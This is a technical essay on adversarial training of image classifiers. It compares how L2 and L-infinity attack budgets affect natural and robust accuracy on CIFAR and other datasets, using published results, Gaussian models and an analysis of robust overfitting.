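MadryLab, Mądry's research group, published a set of CIFAR-10 networks with its *robustness* software library in 2019. All are ResNet-50s, and they differ only in the attack used in training. The robust accuracy below is measured against 100 steps of PGD, with the same norm and radius as in training.

| Training attack | Natural accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
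|---|---|---|
| None | 95.25 | – |
| L2, 0.25 | 92.77 | 81.19 |
| L2, 0.5 | 90.83 | 70.11 |
| L2, 1.0 | 81.62 | 52.61 |
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 87.03 | 53.29 |

L2 training at a larger radius also lowers natural accuracy. Compared with the undefended network, accuracy drops by 4.4 points at a radius of 0.5 and by 13.6 points at 1.0, more than the 8.2 points lost with L-infinity training at 8/255. The group reused the settings of ordinary training without tuning them and expected tuning to raise robust accuracy by a few points, so small differences in this table mean little.

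*MMA Training* (2018) tests a longer series of radii, five in L2 and eight in L-infinity. These results are for its baseline, plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10, with one WideResNet-28-4 trained at each radius. The undefended network reached 94.92% natural accuracy. Each row below pairs an L2 radius with an L-infinity radius that gave about the same robust accuracy.

| L2 radius | Natural (%) | Robust (%) | L-infinity radius | Natural (%) | Robust (%) |
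|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 89.10 | 65.61 | 4/255 | 90.44 | 66.31 |
| 1.0 | 83.25 | 46.08 | 8/255 | 85.14 | 46.47 |
| 1.5 | 75.80 | 33.72 | 12/255 | 77.86 | 32.13 |
| 2.0 | 71.05 | 23.15 | 16/255 | 68.86 | 22.73 |
| 2.5 | 65.17 | 17.27 | 20/255 | 61.06 | 15.66 |

Natural accuracy falls with each row in both norms, by a total of 24 points under L2 and 29 under L-infinity. Within a row, the two norms differ by at most 4.1 points. L-infinity training gives higher natural accuracy than L2 training in the first three rows and lower accuracy in the last two. There was only one run per radius, so chance could account for the smaller differences.

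The large-radius figures also depend on how training begins. At L-infinity radii of 24, 28 and 32/255, which the table leaves out, plain adversarial training failed, with natural accuracy of 10 to 11%, about the same as guessing among ten classes. When the radius grew from zero to 24/255 over the first 50 epochs, natural accuracy reached 58.36%. The same gradual start raised natural accuracy at 20/255 from 61.06% to 65.81%, nearly matching the 66.21% that L2 training at radius 2.5 reached with a gradual start.

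Adversarial training with very small budgets lowers natural accuracy only slightly in either norm. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2021) uses it to make networks cope with blur, noise, fog and similar damage to images. The radii that worked best for this on CIFAR-10 were 1/255 in L-infinity and 0.1 in L2, far below the usual ones. Natural accuracy was 93.3% and 93.6% respectively, compared with 95.1% for the undefended network.

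In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, Hou and Liu (2026) trained separate networks at several L-infinity radii between zero and the standard budget. The table gives the networks' natural accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Network | Undefended | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 95.09 | 93.09 | 91.11 | 88.51 | 84.07 |
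| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10 | 95.37 | 94.67 | 93.22 | 90.91 | 86.40 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 75.42 | 69.83 | 66.11 | 61.08 | 55.62 |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-28-10 | 78.38 | 74.54 | 71.43 | 67.18 | 60.24 |

Halving the L-infinity radius to 4/255 gives the smaller network a natural accuracy of 88.51% on CIFAR-10, close to the 88.83% that Jin and colleagues obtained with a similar network under the standard L2 budget. Most of the usual natural-accuracy advantage of L2 training on this dataset therefore disappears at this smaller L-infinity budget. On CIFAR-100, the L2 natural accuracy of 64.21% falls between the L-infinity results for 2/255 and 4/255.

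Training at the same radius lowers natural accuracy more on some datasets than on others. With ResNet-18, training at 1/255 lowers it by 2.0 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.6 on CIFAR-100. In the *MMA Training* experiments on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, plain adversarial training at an L-infinity radius of 0.3, almost ten times the standard budget, lowered natural accuracy from 99.21% to 98.96%. The drop grew to 2.6 points at 0.4, and training failed at 0.45.

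Hou and Liu trained these networks to show why a single network for all radii would be useful, and then built one. Their Threat Conditional Network takes the radius as a second input, and a small added module turns it into a scale and a shift for each channel of the network's internal features. The radius varies at random during training, with zero the most frequent value. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and the radius input at 8/255, this network reached 87.44% natural accuracy and 45.16% robust accuracy, compared with 84.07% and 43.10% for the network trained only at 8/255. The loss of natural accuracy at a given radius therefore depends partly on the training method.

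With the radius input set to zero, the same network reached 93.85% natural accuracy, but its accuracy under an 8/255 attack fell to 11.68%. To get both 93.85% natural accuracy and 45.16% robust accuracy, a user would have to know in advance which images an attacker had altered.

### Three ways to match the budgets

Natural accuracy depends heavily on the radius, so a fair comparison of the norms needs radii that are equal in some sense. At least three ways of choosing them are reasonable, and they give different answers.

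The simplest way to match the two budgets is to give both attackers the same maximum L2 distance. An L-infinity budget of 8/255 then corresponds to an L2 radius of 1.74, the distance from the center of the cube to a corner. The L2 ball contains the whole cube, so the L2 attacker can make every change the L-infinity attacker can, and more. Matching the largest change to a single value instead gives an L2 radius of 8/255, about 0.03, and the ball then fits inside the cube.

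Araujo and colleagues matched by volume. In d dimensions, a ball has the same volume as a cube of L-infinity radius ε when its radius is

r = ε · (2/√π) · Γ(d/2 + 1)^(1/d) ≈ ε · √(2d/(πe))

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. For 3,072 values, r is about 26.9 times ε, so 8/255 corresponds to an L2 radius of 0.84. In their experiments, adversarial training at equal volume gave a natural accuracy of 85% under both norms, against 94% for the undefended network. They rounded these figures to whole percentages, so a difference of almost a point could be hidden.

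Volume is an odd measure of an attacker's power because it is extremely sensitive to the radius. In 3,072 dimensions, increasing the radius by 1% multiplies the volume by more than ten trillion. The cube allowed by the standard L-infinity budget has about 10⁶⁹¹ times the volume of the standard L2 ball, but no attack is more effective by anything close to that factor.

Matching by attack success means choosing radii at which the two attacks fool networks equally often. An L-infinity radius of 8/255 then corresponds to an L2 radius of about 1.0 in both the *MMA Training* series and the MadryLab networks. The ratio is similar for undefended networks. Under 20-step PGD, MadryLab's undefended network kept 8.66% accuracy at an L2 radius of 0.25 and 0.28% at 0.5. Hou and Liu's kept 8.94% at an L-infinity radius of 2/255 and 0.14% at 4/255. Each 1/255 of L-infinity radius therefore corresponds to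 roughly 0.125 of L2 radius, although the two undefended networks have different architectures.

This method is partly circular when it uses defended networks. Their robust accuracy depends on how well training went as well as on the attack, so a budget can look demanding because training against it went badly. Images that the network already misclassifies also count as successes for the attacker, so the matching depends partly on natural accuracy, which is one of the quantities being compared. Undefended networks avoid the first problem, but their accuracy is near zero at half the standard L-infinity radius, so they can't be used to match the full budget directly.

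The next table applies each rule to the natural accuracies from *MMA Training*, where L-infinity training at 8/255 gave 85.14%. Figures marked "about" are estimates from linear interpolation between neighbouring radii.

| Matching rule | L2 radius | Natural accuracy under L2 (%) | Difference from L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard budgets) | 0.50 | 89.10 | +3.96 |
| Equal volume | 0.84 | about 85.1 | about 0 |
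| Equal attack success | 1.0 | 83.25 | −1.89 |
| Equal greatest L2 length | 1.74 | about 73.5 | about −11.6 |

L2 training therefore looks better for natural accuracy, the same or much worse, depending on how the budgets are chosen. On the MadryLab networks, L2 training is 3.8 points ahead at the standard budgets, about 2.5 behind at equal volume and 5.4 behind at equal attack success. Estimated in the same way, the L2 radius that reduces natural accuracy as much as an L-infinity budget of 8/255 is about 0.84 in *MMA Training* and 0.7 for the MadryLab networks. Both are well above the standard L2 budget of 0.5, so that budget is the milder of the two standard budgets for plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Shape could still matter at equal length, but these experiments don't show that L2 training is inherently better for natural accuracy.

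### Pairings in studies of several norms

Research on networks that resist several norms at once uses other combinations of radii. Jin and colleagues report results for two combinations, one with 2/255 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2, and the other with 8/255 and 1.5. Both also include an L1 budget of 12, which limits the sum of the absolute changes. The ranges below cover the four training methods in their comparison, tested on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack.

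| Radii (L-infinity, L2) | Natural accuracy (%) | Robust, L-infinity (%) | Robust, L2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 and 0.5 | 85.6–87.2 | 72.1–73.6 | 63.6–65.3 |
| 8/255 and 1.5 | 74.4–83.5 | 41.0–43.4 | 25.5–37.6 |

These radii come from the appendix of *RAMP* (2024), a paper on training against several norms, and weren't chosen to make the budgets equal. The appendix changes one radius at a time and leaves the others at their usual values. It uses L-infinity radii of 2/255, 4/255, 12/255 and 16/255, and L2 radii of 0.25, 0.75, 1.0 and 1.5. The first pair therefore has an unusually small L-infinity budget, and the second has an unusually large L2 budget.

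In both pairs, the L2 attack is harder to withstand, whereas at the standard budgets the L-infinity attack is harder. In the first pair, the longest change within the L-infinity budget of 2/255 has an L2 length of 0.43, so the cube of allowed L-infinity changes lies entirely inside the L2 ball of radius 0.5. An image that withstands every L2 attack must therefore also withstand every L-infinity attack. In the second pair, the corners of the cube have an L2 length of 1.74 and extend beyond the ball's radius of 1.5, but almost all of the cube's volume is inside the ball.

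Natural accuracy is 3.7 to 12.2 points lower with the second pair of radii for all four methods. Both radii are larger in that pair, and every network is trained for several norms at once, so the drop can't be attributed to either norm.

### An experiment that could separate radius from norm for AWP

A larger radius makes plain adversarial training more costly to natural accuracy, but it doesn't follow that AWP will add to that cost.

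A direct test would train networks with and without AWP at several radii in each norm. It would need to keep the architecture, the rule for choosing a checkpoint and the limit γ on the weight shift the same, and increase the PGD step size with the radius so that the attack remained equally thorough. It would also need several runs at each setting, because many of AWP's effects on natural accuracy are smaller than one percentage point.

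Such a test wouldn't need a rule for matching the budgets, because the question would be whether AWP's effect on natural accuracy changes sign within each norm. If the radius is responsible for the AWP pattern, AWP should raise natural accuracy on CIFAR at small L-infinity radii, such as 2/255, and lower it at L2 radii of 1.0 or more. If the norm is responsible, AWP should keep lowering natural accuracy under L-infinity and raising it under L2 as the radius changes. CIFAR-100 would suit this test better than CIFAR-10, where the L2 gain was small and the size of the L-infinity loss is in doubt.

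## Why the shape of the norm changes the best classifier

Experiments on networks can't easily separate the effect of an attack budget's size from the effect of its shape, because any rule for giving two norms equal budgets is open to dispute. A simple statistical model avoids this problem because its best classifier can be calculated exactly at every radius. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2022) studies data drawn from two Gaussian distributions, one for each class. If the classes are equally common, the classifier with the highest accuracy under L2 attack also has the highest natural accuracy. Under L-infinity attack, the most robust classifier is usually a different one, with lower natural accuracy.

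### Two Gaussian classes

In the model, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input x is a list of numbers called features. Feature i equals y·μᵢ plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, independent of the noise in the other features. In vector notation, x follows N(yμ, I), where I is the identity matrix. A feature with a large μᵢ separates the classes well, and one with μᵢ near zero barely helps predict the label.

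A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and answers with the sign of the total, w·x. Its natural accuracy is

Φ( w·μ / ‖w‖₂ )

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below t. The numerator is the average total in favour of the correct label, and the denominator is the standard deviation of that total.

An attacker tries to push the total towards the wrong sign. With an L2 budget of ε, the most damaging change moves x directly against w and lowers the total by ε‖w‖₂. With an L-infinity budget, the attacker shifts every feature by ε against the sign of its weight. This lowers the total by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The robust accuracies are therefore

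L2: Φ( w·μ / ‖w‖₂ − ε )

L-infinity: Φ( (w·μ − ε‖w‖₁) / ‖w‖₂ )

Both are cases of a formula that Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi (2022) prove in *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training*.

The L2 attacker subtracts the same ε whatever the weights are, so the weights that maximise natural accuracy, w = μ, also maximise robust accuracy.

The L-infinity penalty depends on the weights. Suppose all the means are positive, which is only a matter of flipping the sign of some features. Negative weights then never help, and the numerator becomes the sum of wᵢ(μᵢ − ε). This is the original problem with every mean reduced by ε. A feature whose mean is below ε would now contribute a negative amount, so it gets no weight at all. The best weights are

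wᵢ = μᵢ − ε if μᵢ > ε, and 0 otherwise

Statisticians call this operation soft-thresholding.

More complicated classifiers can't do better. Suppose the L-infinity attacker always shifts each feature towards the other class by ε, or by μᵢ where that is smaller. Any classifier then has to separate two Gaussian clouds with these reduced means, and the soft-thresholded rule is the best possible way to do that. The same argument works under L2, with an attacker who moves every point a distance ε along the line between the two centres. Dobriban and colleagues prove the L2 result for all classifiers even when the classes are unequal, but their L-infinity theorem for unequal classes covers only linear classifiers.

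### A worked example

With one strong feature with a mean of 1.5 and 400 weak features with a mean of 0.1 each, the length of μ is √(1.5² + 400 × 0.1²) = 2.5, so the best natural accuracy is Φ(2.5), or 99.4%. The strong feature alone gives Φ(1.5), or 93.3%. A single weak feature alone gives 54.0%, but adding all 400 to the strong feature raises accuracy by about six points.

Now suppose an L-infinity attacker can shift every feature by up to 0.1. With w = μ, the weights sum to 41.5, so robust accuracy is Φ((6.25 − 4.15)/2.5) = Φ(0.84), or 80.0%. Soft-thresholding sets the weight of every weak feature to zero, leaving a classifier that uses only the strong feature. Its natural accuracy is 93.3%, and its robust accuracy is Φ(1.4), or 91.9%.

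A shift of 0.1 in all 401 features has an L2 length of almost exactly 2, so an L2 attacker with radius 2 can move an input about as far as the L-infinity attacker can. The classifier that uses every feature is still the best against the L2 attacker.

| Classifier | Natural accuracy (%) | Robust, L-infinity 0.1 (%) | Robust, L2 radius 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features, w = μ | 99.4 | 80.0 | 69.1 |
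| Strong feature only | 93.3 | 91.9 | 30.9 |

The L2 attack does more damage than the L-infinity attack to the classifier with all the features, but defending against it does not lower natural accuracy. At an L2 radius of 1.66, the two attacks both lower that classifier's accuracy to 80.0%, and the best weights against the L2 attack are still μ, so the difference between the norms in this model comes from shape alone. Natural accuracy is unaffected at any L2 radius below 2.5. At 2.5 or more, the attacker can make the two clouds coincide, and every classifier fails.

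Under L-infinity, the loss of natural accuracy rises steeply with the radius. At a radius of 0.05, the weak features keep half their weight and the best robust classifier has 99.1% natural accuracy, a loss of 0.3 points compared with 6.1 at a radius of 0.1. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban, 2021) proves that for small radii the loss is at most proportional to ε². In the worked example, this bound holds for radii up to about 0.075. The paper also proves that the loss shrinks very quickly as the best possible natural accuracy approaches 100%.

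Robustness to L-infinity attacks doesn't always reduce natural accuracy. If 625 features all had a mean of 0.1, a radius of 0.05 would halve every weight, leave the direction of w unchanged and keep natural accuracy at 99.4%. Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues show that, with independent noise, the ordinary and robust optimum coincide only when all the non-zero means are equal in size and at least as large as the radius ε. They call such symmetry unimaginable in practice. The loss of natural accuracy under L-infinity therefore depends on how unevenly the information is spread over the features and how many features are weak relative to the radius.

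### What the formulas imply for AWP

The worked example compares a robust classifier with an ordinary one, but the formulas also apply to the AWP result, which compares two adversarially trained networks. Under L2 attacks, a linear classifier with natural accuracy Φ(t) has robust accuracy Φ(t − ε), so whichever of two such classifiers has the higher robust accuracy must also have the higher natural accuracy.

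Under L-infinity attacks, a defence can raise robust accuracy in two ways. It can remove weight from features that carry no information, which also raises natural accuracy, or from features that are informative but weak, which lowers natural accuracy.

This fits the AWP case study quite well, since natural accuracy always rose there under L2 but sometimes rose and sometimes fell under L-infinity. The model allows both outcomes under L-infinity, so it doesn't explain by itself why the results for digits and photographs differ. Explaining that would require showing that classifiers of photographs depend more on weak features than classifiers of digits do.

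### Weak features and the claim of an inherent trade-off

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) makes an earlier and better-known argument that also relies on weak features. It constructs a dataset in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. One strong feature equals the correct label, y, 95% of the time and −y otherwise. There are also d weak features, each with mean η·y and standard deviation 1. If η is 3/√d, a classifier that averages the weak features has more than 99% natural accuracy. With 10,000 weak features, η is 0.03.

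An L-infinity attacker with a radius of 2η, here 0.06, can shift the mean of every weak feature from η to −η. The weak features then look exactly as they would for the other class, and the averaging classifier is wrong almost every time. The strong feature, whose value is 1 or −1, hardly changes. From this Tsipras and colleagues derive a limit for all classifiers. With p for the reliability of the strong feature, a classifier with natural accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most

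δ · p / (1 − p)

When p = 0.95, a classifier with 99% natural accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy. A classifier that uses only the strong feature gets 95% on both. The limit holds even with unlimited training data, so the conflict between the two accuracies in this dataset comes from the data, not the training method.

The theorem covers only L-infinity attacks. Its construction does not work under L2, where the weak features together are safer to rely on than the strong feature. Shifting 10,000 weak features by 0.06 each is a change of L2 length 6, and this length is the same for any number of weak features because η shrinks as d grows. Flipping the strong feature takes a change of length 2. At an L2 radius of 1, which is enough to bring the strong feature to zero, the averaging classifier still has a robust accuracy of Φ(3 − 1), or 97.7%.

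Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same effect in real images by training a linear classifier to distinguish handwritten fives from sevens in MNIST. After ordinary training, the classifier gave weight even to pixels very weakly correlated with the label. After L-infinity adversarial training at a radius of 0.2, it gave no weight to pixels below a certain correlation, much as soft-thresholding predicts. The accuracy figures are less useful, because the adversarially trained classifier reportedly scored 74.65% on attacked test images and 70.05% on unmodified ones, which is impossible if the attacker may leave an image unchanged.

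### When L2 robustness costs natural accuracy too

The result that L2 robustness is free depends on several assumptions, and it can fail if any one of them does.

Dobriban and colleagues mainly study classes of unequal size. In one of their examples, 20% of the data are positive, μ has length 1 and the L2 radius is 0.5. The best ordinary classifier already favours the common class. The best robust classifier favours it more, because the attack makes the features less informative and the class sizes relatively more so. By their formulas, switching from the ordinary classifier to the robust one lowers natural accuracy from 88.8% to 86.3% and raises robust accuracy from 79.2% to 81.4%. The loss in natural accuracy falls on the rare class, where the share of unmodified examples classified correctly drops from 62% to 35%. Class imbalance can't explain the losses on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where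 every class has the same number of images.

A third class can have a similar effect even if all the classes are equally common. Dobriban and colleagues place three Gaussian clouds on a line and compare classifiers that divide the line into one interval per class. In some cases, the best robust classifier never predicts the middle class. With centres at −1, 0 and 1 and an L2 radius of 0.3, the best ordinary classifier has 58.9% natural and 43.9% robust accuracy, while one that ignores the middle class has 56.1% and 50.5%. These clouds overlap heavily. When equally common classes are far enough apart, the best robust boundaries are the same as the ordinary ones, so L2 robustness again requires no loss of natural accuracy.

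The assumption of equal noise probably matters most for images. Suppose there are just two features, one with a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1, as before, and the other with a mean of only 0.1 but a standard deviation of 0.05. The best ordinary classifier relies heavily on the second, low-noise feature and has 99.4% natural accuracy. An L2 attacker with a radius of 0.2 can flip the sign of that feature's mean, which leaves the classifier with 24.1% robust accuracy. The best robust linear classifier gives the low-noise feature much less weight and has 94.0% natural and 90.8% robust accuracy. With unequal noise, an L2 attacker can cause almost the same loss as the L-infinity attacker did in the first example.

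### The effect of limited training data

So far the classifier's designer has known the means exactly. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi calculate what happens when a linear classifier has to learn them by adversarial training on a limited number of examples. The outcome depends on whether the training data are separable, meaning that some linear classifier labels every training example correctly even under attack. The data are usually separable when there are few examples relative to the number of features. The table shows how natural accuracy changes, compared with an undefended classifier, as the training radius grows from zero.

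| Training data | L2 training | L-infinity training |
|---|---|---|
| Separable | No change | Falls |
| Not separable | Rises | Rises at first, then falls |

Simulations with 400 features, averaged over 100 runs, matched the calculations closely.

The result for L2 is flat because an L2 attack reduces every linear classifier's margin (the distance from its boundary to the nearest training example) by the same ε. When the data are separable, training ends at the classifier with the largest margin, which is therefore the same at every radius. When the data aren't separable, the attack acts like a penalty on large weights, which can reduce the influence of noise in the training set. An L-infinity attack also adds a penalty, but at larger radii it removes useful features as well.

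Separability is harder at a larger radius, so a dataset can move from the upper row of the table to the lower row as the radius grows. Under L-infinity, natural accuracy may then fall, rise and fall again.

Neural networks don't follow the linear theory closely. In that theory, adversarial training never helps natural accuracy while the data are separable, and the gains appear only when there are more examples. Tsipras and colleagues trained networks on subsets of different sizes and found that adversarial training sometimes raised natural accuracy when there were few images, most clearly on MNIST. With more images, it lowered natural accuracy. This happened under both norms.

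### Boundaries that suit one norm and not the other

Even a classifier that makes no mistakes on unmodified inputs may be unable to achieve the best possible robustness under both norms at once. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) shows this with two classes that lie on concentric spheres. For each norm, the most robust boundary consists of the points equally far from both classes under that norm.

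Under L2, this boundary is a third sphere halfway between the two. Under L-infinity, the set of points within a given distance is a cube. To find a boundary point, one can place a cube against the top of the inner sphere and enlarge it until its far corners touch the outer sphere. The centre of the cube is on the boundary. In many dimensions a cube's corners are very far from its centre, so they reach the outer sphere while the cube is still small. With radii of 1 and 2 and 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR image, the centre of the cube is only about 0.03 from the inner sphere, while the L2 boundary is 0.5 away. A classifier with the ideal L-infinity boundary would fail against tiny L2 changes near that point.

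Khoury and Hadfield-Menell use this result to answer a criticism of adversarial training. An MNIST network trained against L-infinity attacks kept only 35% accuracy under L2 attacks, and the researchers who measured this said that its defence overfitted to the L-infinity norm. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell reply that the network did what it was trained to do, because the best boundaries for the two norms differ.

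Both boundaries in the example have perfect natural accuracy, so the theorem concerns a conflict between two kinds of robustness, not a loss of natural accuracy. The conflict is milder in practice. In Araujo and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, most of the protection gained under one norm carried over to the other.

### Are the classes in real datasets far enough apart?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, dispute that image datasets contain an inherent trade-off between accuracy and robustness. They call a set of classes r-separated if any two examples from different classes are at least 2r apart. They prove that a classifier with perfect natural accuracy and perfect robust accuracy at radius r exists for such data.

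The proof works for any norm and uses a classifier that assigns each input to the nearest class. An example from class A that moves by at most r is still within r of class A. It started at least 2r from every other class, so it is still at least r from all of them. The nearest class is therefore still A, except for possible ties when the example is exactly r from both A and another class.

Yang and colleagues then measured the L-infinity distance between each image and the nearest image with a different label. The L-infinity radius in their experiments is 0.031, so the theorem requires a distance of at least 0.062.

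| Dataset | Smallest distance within the training set | Smallest distance from test to training images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 |

The SVHN training figure leaves out three images, including one that appears twice with different labels and another that is clearly mislabeled. Both datasets pass the test easily, and Yang and colleagues conclude that current training methods cause the loss of accuracy. They add that dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, recovers some of the lost accuracy. They also trained some networks with access to the test images to check that ordinary networks can represent a robust and accurate classifier. These networks reached 100.00% natural accuracy and at least 99.90% robust accuracy at the same radius on both datasets.

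AWP lowered natural accuracy on CIFAR-10 but raised it on SVHN, where the smallest distance between classes is less than half as large. This counts against the explanation that accuracy fell on CIFAR-10 because its classes are too close together for the L-infinity budget, since accuracy should then have fallen more on SVHN.

The measurements are much weaker evidence that no trade-off exists. The theorem requires that all possible images of different classes be far apart, while the measurements cover only tens of thousands of images. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that close pairs must be rare because none appear between the test and training sets. The Gaussian example shows that a large sample can contain no close pairs even when there is a trade-off. If we drew 25,000 points from each of its two classes, the closest pair with different labels would typically be about 2.8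 apart in L-infinity, because any two points differ by random noise in 401 features and at least one of those differences is nearly always large. That is fourteen times the 0.2 that the theorem requires for a radius of 0.1, so a perfect and robust classifier of the 50,000 points exists. But on new points, no classifier can have more than 91.9% robust accuracy, and the one that achieves this loses six percentage points of natural accuracy.

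The same example weakens the reply of Yang and colleagues to Tsipras and colleagues. Yang and colleagues point out that the trade-off theorem needs a radius at least as large as the distance between the class means of a weak feature, whereas real attack radii are far smaller than the distance between real images of different classes. These distances can differ greatly. In the Gaussian example, the class means of a weak feature are 0.2 apart while the closest points are 2.8 apart, and only the distance between the means determines whether the feature is worth using. The networks trained on the test images have a similar limitation, since they show what a network can memorise rather than what it can learn from other images.

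There are better reasons to think that an accurate and robust classifier of photographs is possible. People recognise the objects in photographs, and changes of 8/255 rarely alter what they see. Tsipras and colleagues accept that this is a common assumption, but note that people score lower than the best models on some benchmarks. They suggest that models may get their extra accuracy from brittle features that people ignore, in which case a robust model would have to give up that extra accuracy.

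We can infer little about the L2 budget from these measurements. Two images that are 0.212 apart in L-infinity are at least 0.212 apart in L2, but the theorem requires a separation of about 1.0 for the standard L2 radius of 0.5. The real L2 distances are probably much larger than this minimum, because different photographs differ in nearly every pixel. Yang and colleagues didn't measure L2 distances or include CIFAR-100.

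### From Gaussian clouds to deep networks

The simplest form of the Gaussian model implies that L2 adversarial training should not reduce natural accuracy at any radius. This is wrong for deep networks. Tsipras and colleagues trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 at several radii in each norm and got these results.

| Training attack | Natural accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 92.20 |
| L2, 20/255 | 91.77 |
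| L2, 80/255 | 88.38 |
| L2, 320/255 | 75.75 |
| L-infinity, 2/255 | 89.64 |
| L-infinity, 4/255 | 86.54 |
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 79.57 |

Natural accuracy falls as the radius grows under both norms, as it did in the *MMA Training* and MadryLab experiments. On MNIST, the same training raised natural accuracy slightly at an L2 radius of 0.5, from 99.31% to 99.41%, but lowered it to 97.79% at a radius of 2.5.

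Undefended networks contradict the model even more clearly. According to the L2 formula, the classifier with the highest natural accuracy should also be the hardest to fool. MadryLab's undefended CIFAR-10 network had the highest natural accuracy in its series, yet L2 attacks of radius 0.5 fooled it almost every time.

Unequal noise is a likely reason for both failures. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar brightness, so the differences between them vary far less than the overall brightness. A network can use these differences to gain accuracy, but an L2 attacker can reverse them with a change of small L2 norm, as in the two-feature example. Deep networks also aren't linear, and CIFAR-10 has ten classes instead of two.

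The model may be better suited to explaining the difference between AWP and plain adversarial training. Both methods already push the network away from the patterns that are easiest to reverse, and among such networks natural accuracy and L2 robust accuracy could well rise together. Confirming this explanation would require identifying which features the networks use and checking that, under L-infinity, AWP removes weak but informative features that plain adversarial training keeps. None of these theoretical papers tested AWP.

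## Overfitting, underfitting and the effect of regularisation

The Gaussian models capture little of how a deep network is trained, which may also affect natural accuracy. AWP is a regulariser, a change to training that stops a network from overfitting, meaning learning accidents of the training set that don't carry over to new images. Regularisers harm networks that underfit, meaning they learn too little even from their training images. AWP might therefore raise natural accuracy where plain adversarial training overfits, and lower it where the network already fits the perturbed images poorly.

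This is an interpretation, and nobody has tested it across both norms and all three datasets. Two groups have proposed parts of it. Yu and colleagues argue that resisting large weight shifts takes up some of a network's capacity. Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*, assume that perturbing inputs and weights together makes robust learning much harder, and that this is why AWP sometimes lowers natural accuracy.

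### What the explanation predicts

The natural gap is the difference between natural accuracy on training images and on test images, so

natural accuracy on test images = natural accuracy on training images − natural gap

A regulariser usually lowers both training accuracy and the gap between training and test accuracy. It raises natural accuracy on test images only if the gap shrinks by more than training accuracy falls.

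The standard L2 budget is milder than the L-infinity budget, so a network should have capacity to spare under it, and AWP should raise natural accuracy on all three datasets. CIFAR-100 should gain more than CIFAR-10 under L2 because it has only 500 training images per class, which favours overfitting. Under L-infinity, AWP should still help on SVHN, where the digits are easier to classify, but reduce natural accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. These predictions agree with the AWP case study, but the agreement is weak evidence because the labels "easy" and "hard" come from the same kind of accuracy figures that the explanation is meant to account for. A proper test needs separate measurements of overfitting and underfitting.

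### Robust overfitting in plain adversarial training

Rice and colleagues named robust overfitting and measured it on all three datasets. They used a WideResNet for CIFAR-10 under L-infinity and a PreAct ResNet-18 in all other cases. The table lists accuracies calculated from their error rates, first for the best checkpoint and then averaged over the last five epochs.

| Dataset | Budget | Robust accuracy (%) | Change | Natural accuracy (%) | Change |
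|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | L-infinity | 61.0 → 54.4 | −6.6 | 89.8 → 90.0 | +0.2 |
| SVHN | L2 | 74.8 → 73.6 | −1.2 | 92.8 → 93.0 | +0.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity | 56.8 → 48.6 | −8.2 | 86.1 → 86.6 | +0.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 | 71.6 → 68.9 | −2.7 | 88.7 → 89.0 | +0.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | L-infinity | 28.1 → 21.4 | −6.7 | 52.7 → 54.1 | +1.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | L2 | 43.2 → 37.5 | −5.7 | 62.5 → 60.1 | −2.4 |

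The training curves for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have the same shape. When the learning rate drops to a tenth of its previous value at epoch 100, robust accuracy on test images jumps, then declines while robust accuracy on training images keeps rising. On SVHN the decline starts before the learning rate drops, and under L2 it starts after only nine epochs. Smoother learning-rate schedules made the curves smoother but didn't prevent the decline.

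In five of the six rows, natural accuracy rises slightly late in training while robust accuracy falls. Preventing robust overfitting therefore does not guarantee higher natural accuracy. The exception is CIFAR-100 under L2, where natural accuracy falls by 2.4 points late in training. This is also the setting where AWP most improved natural accuracy at the last checkpoint, by 3.90 points.

Robust overfitting is worse under L-infinity than under L2 on every dataset, both here and in the AWP paper's baselines. However, at the best checkpoint, AWP helped natural accuracy less under L-infinity on all three datasets. A regulariser's benefit to natural accuracy therefore does not simply grow with the amount of robust overfitting, so the explanation depends on its second half, the claim that networks underfit under L-infinity.

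The radius seems to matter as well as the norm. In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) trained on CIFAR-10 at L-infinity radii of 2, 4, 6 and 8/255, and found severe robust overfitting at the larger radii but little at 2/255. A larger radius also makes the training images harder to fit, so overfitting and underfitting push natural accuracy in opposite directions as the radius grows. Without measurements of both, they could be used to explain either a rise or a fall in natural accuracy.

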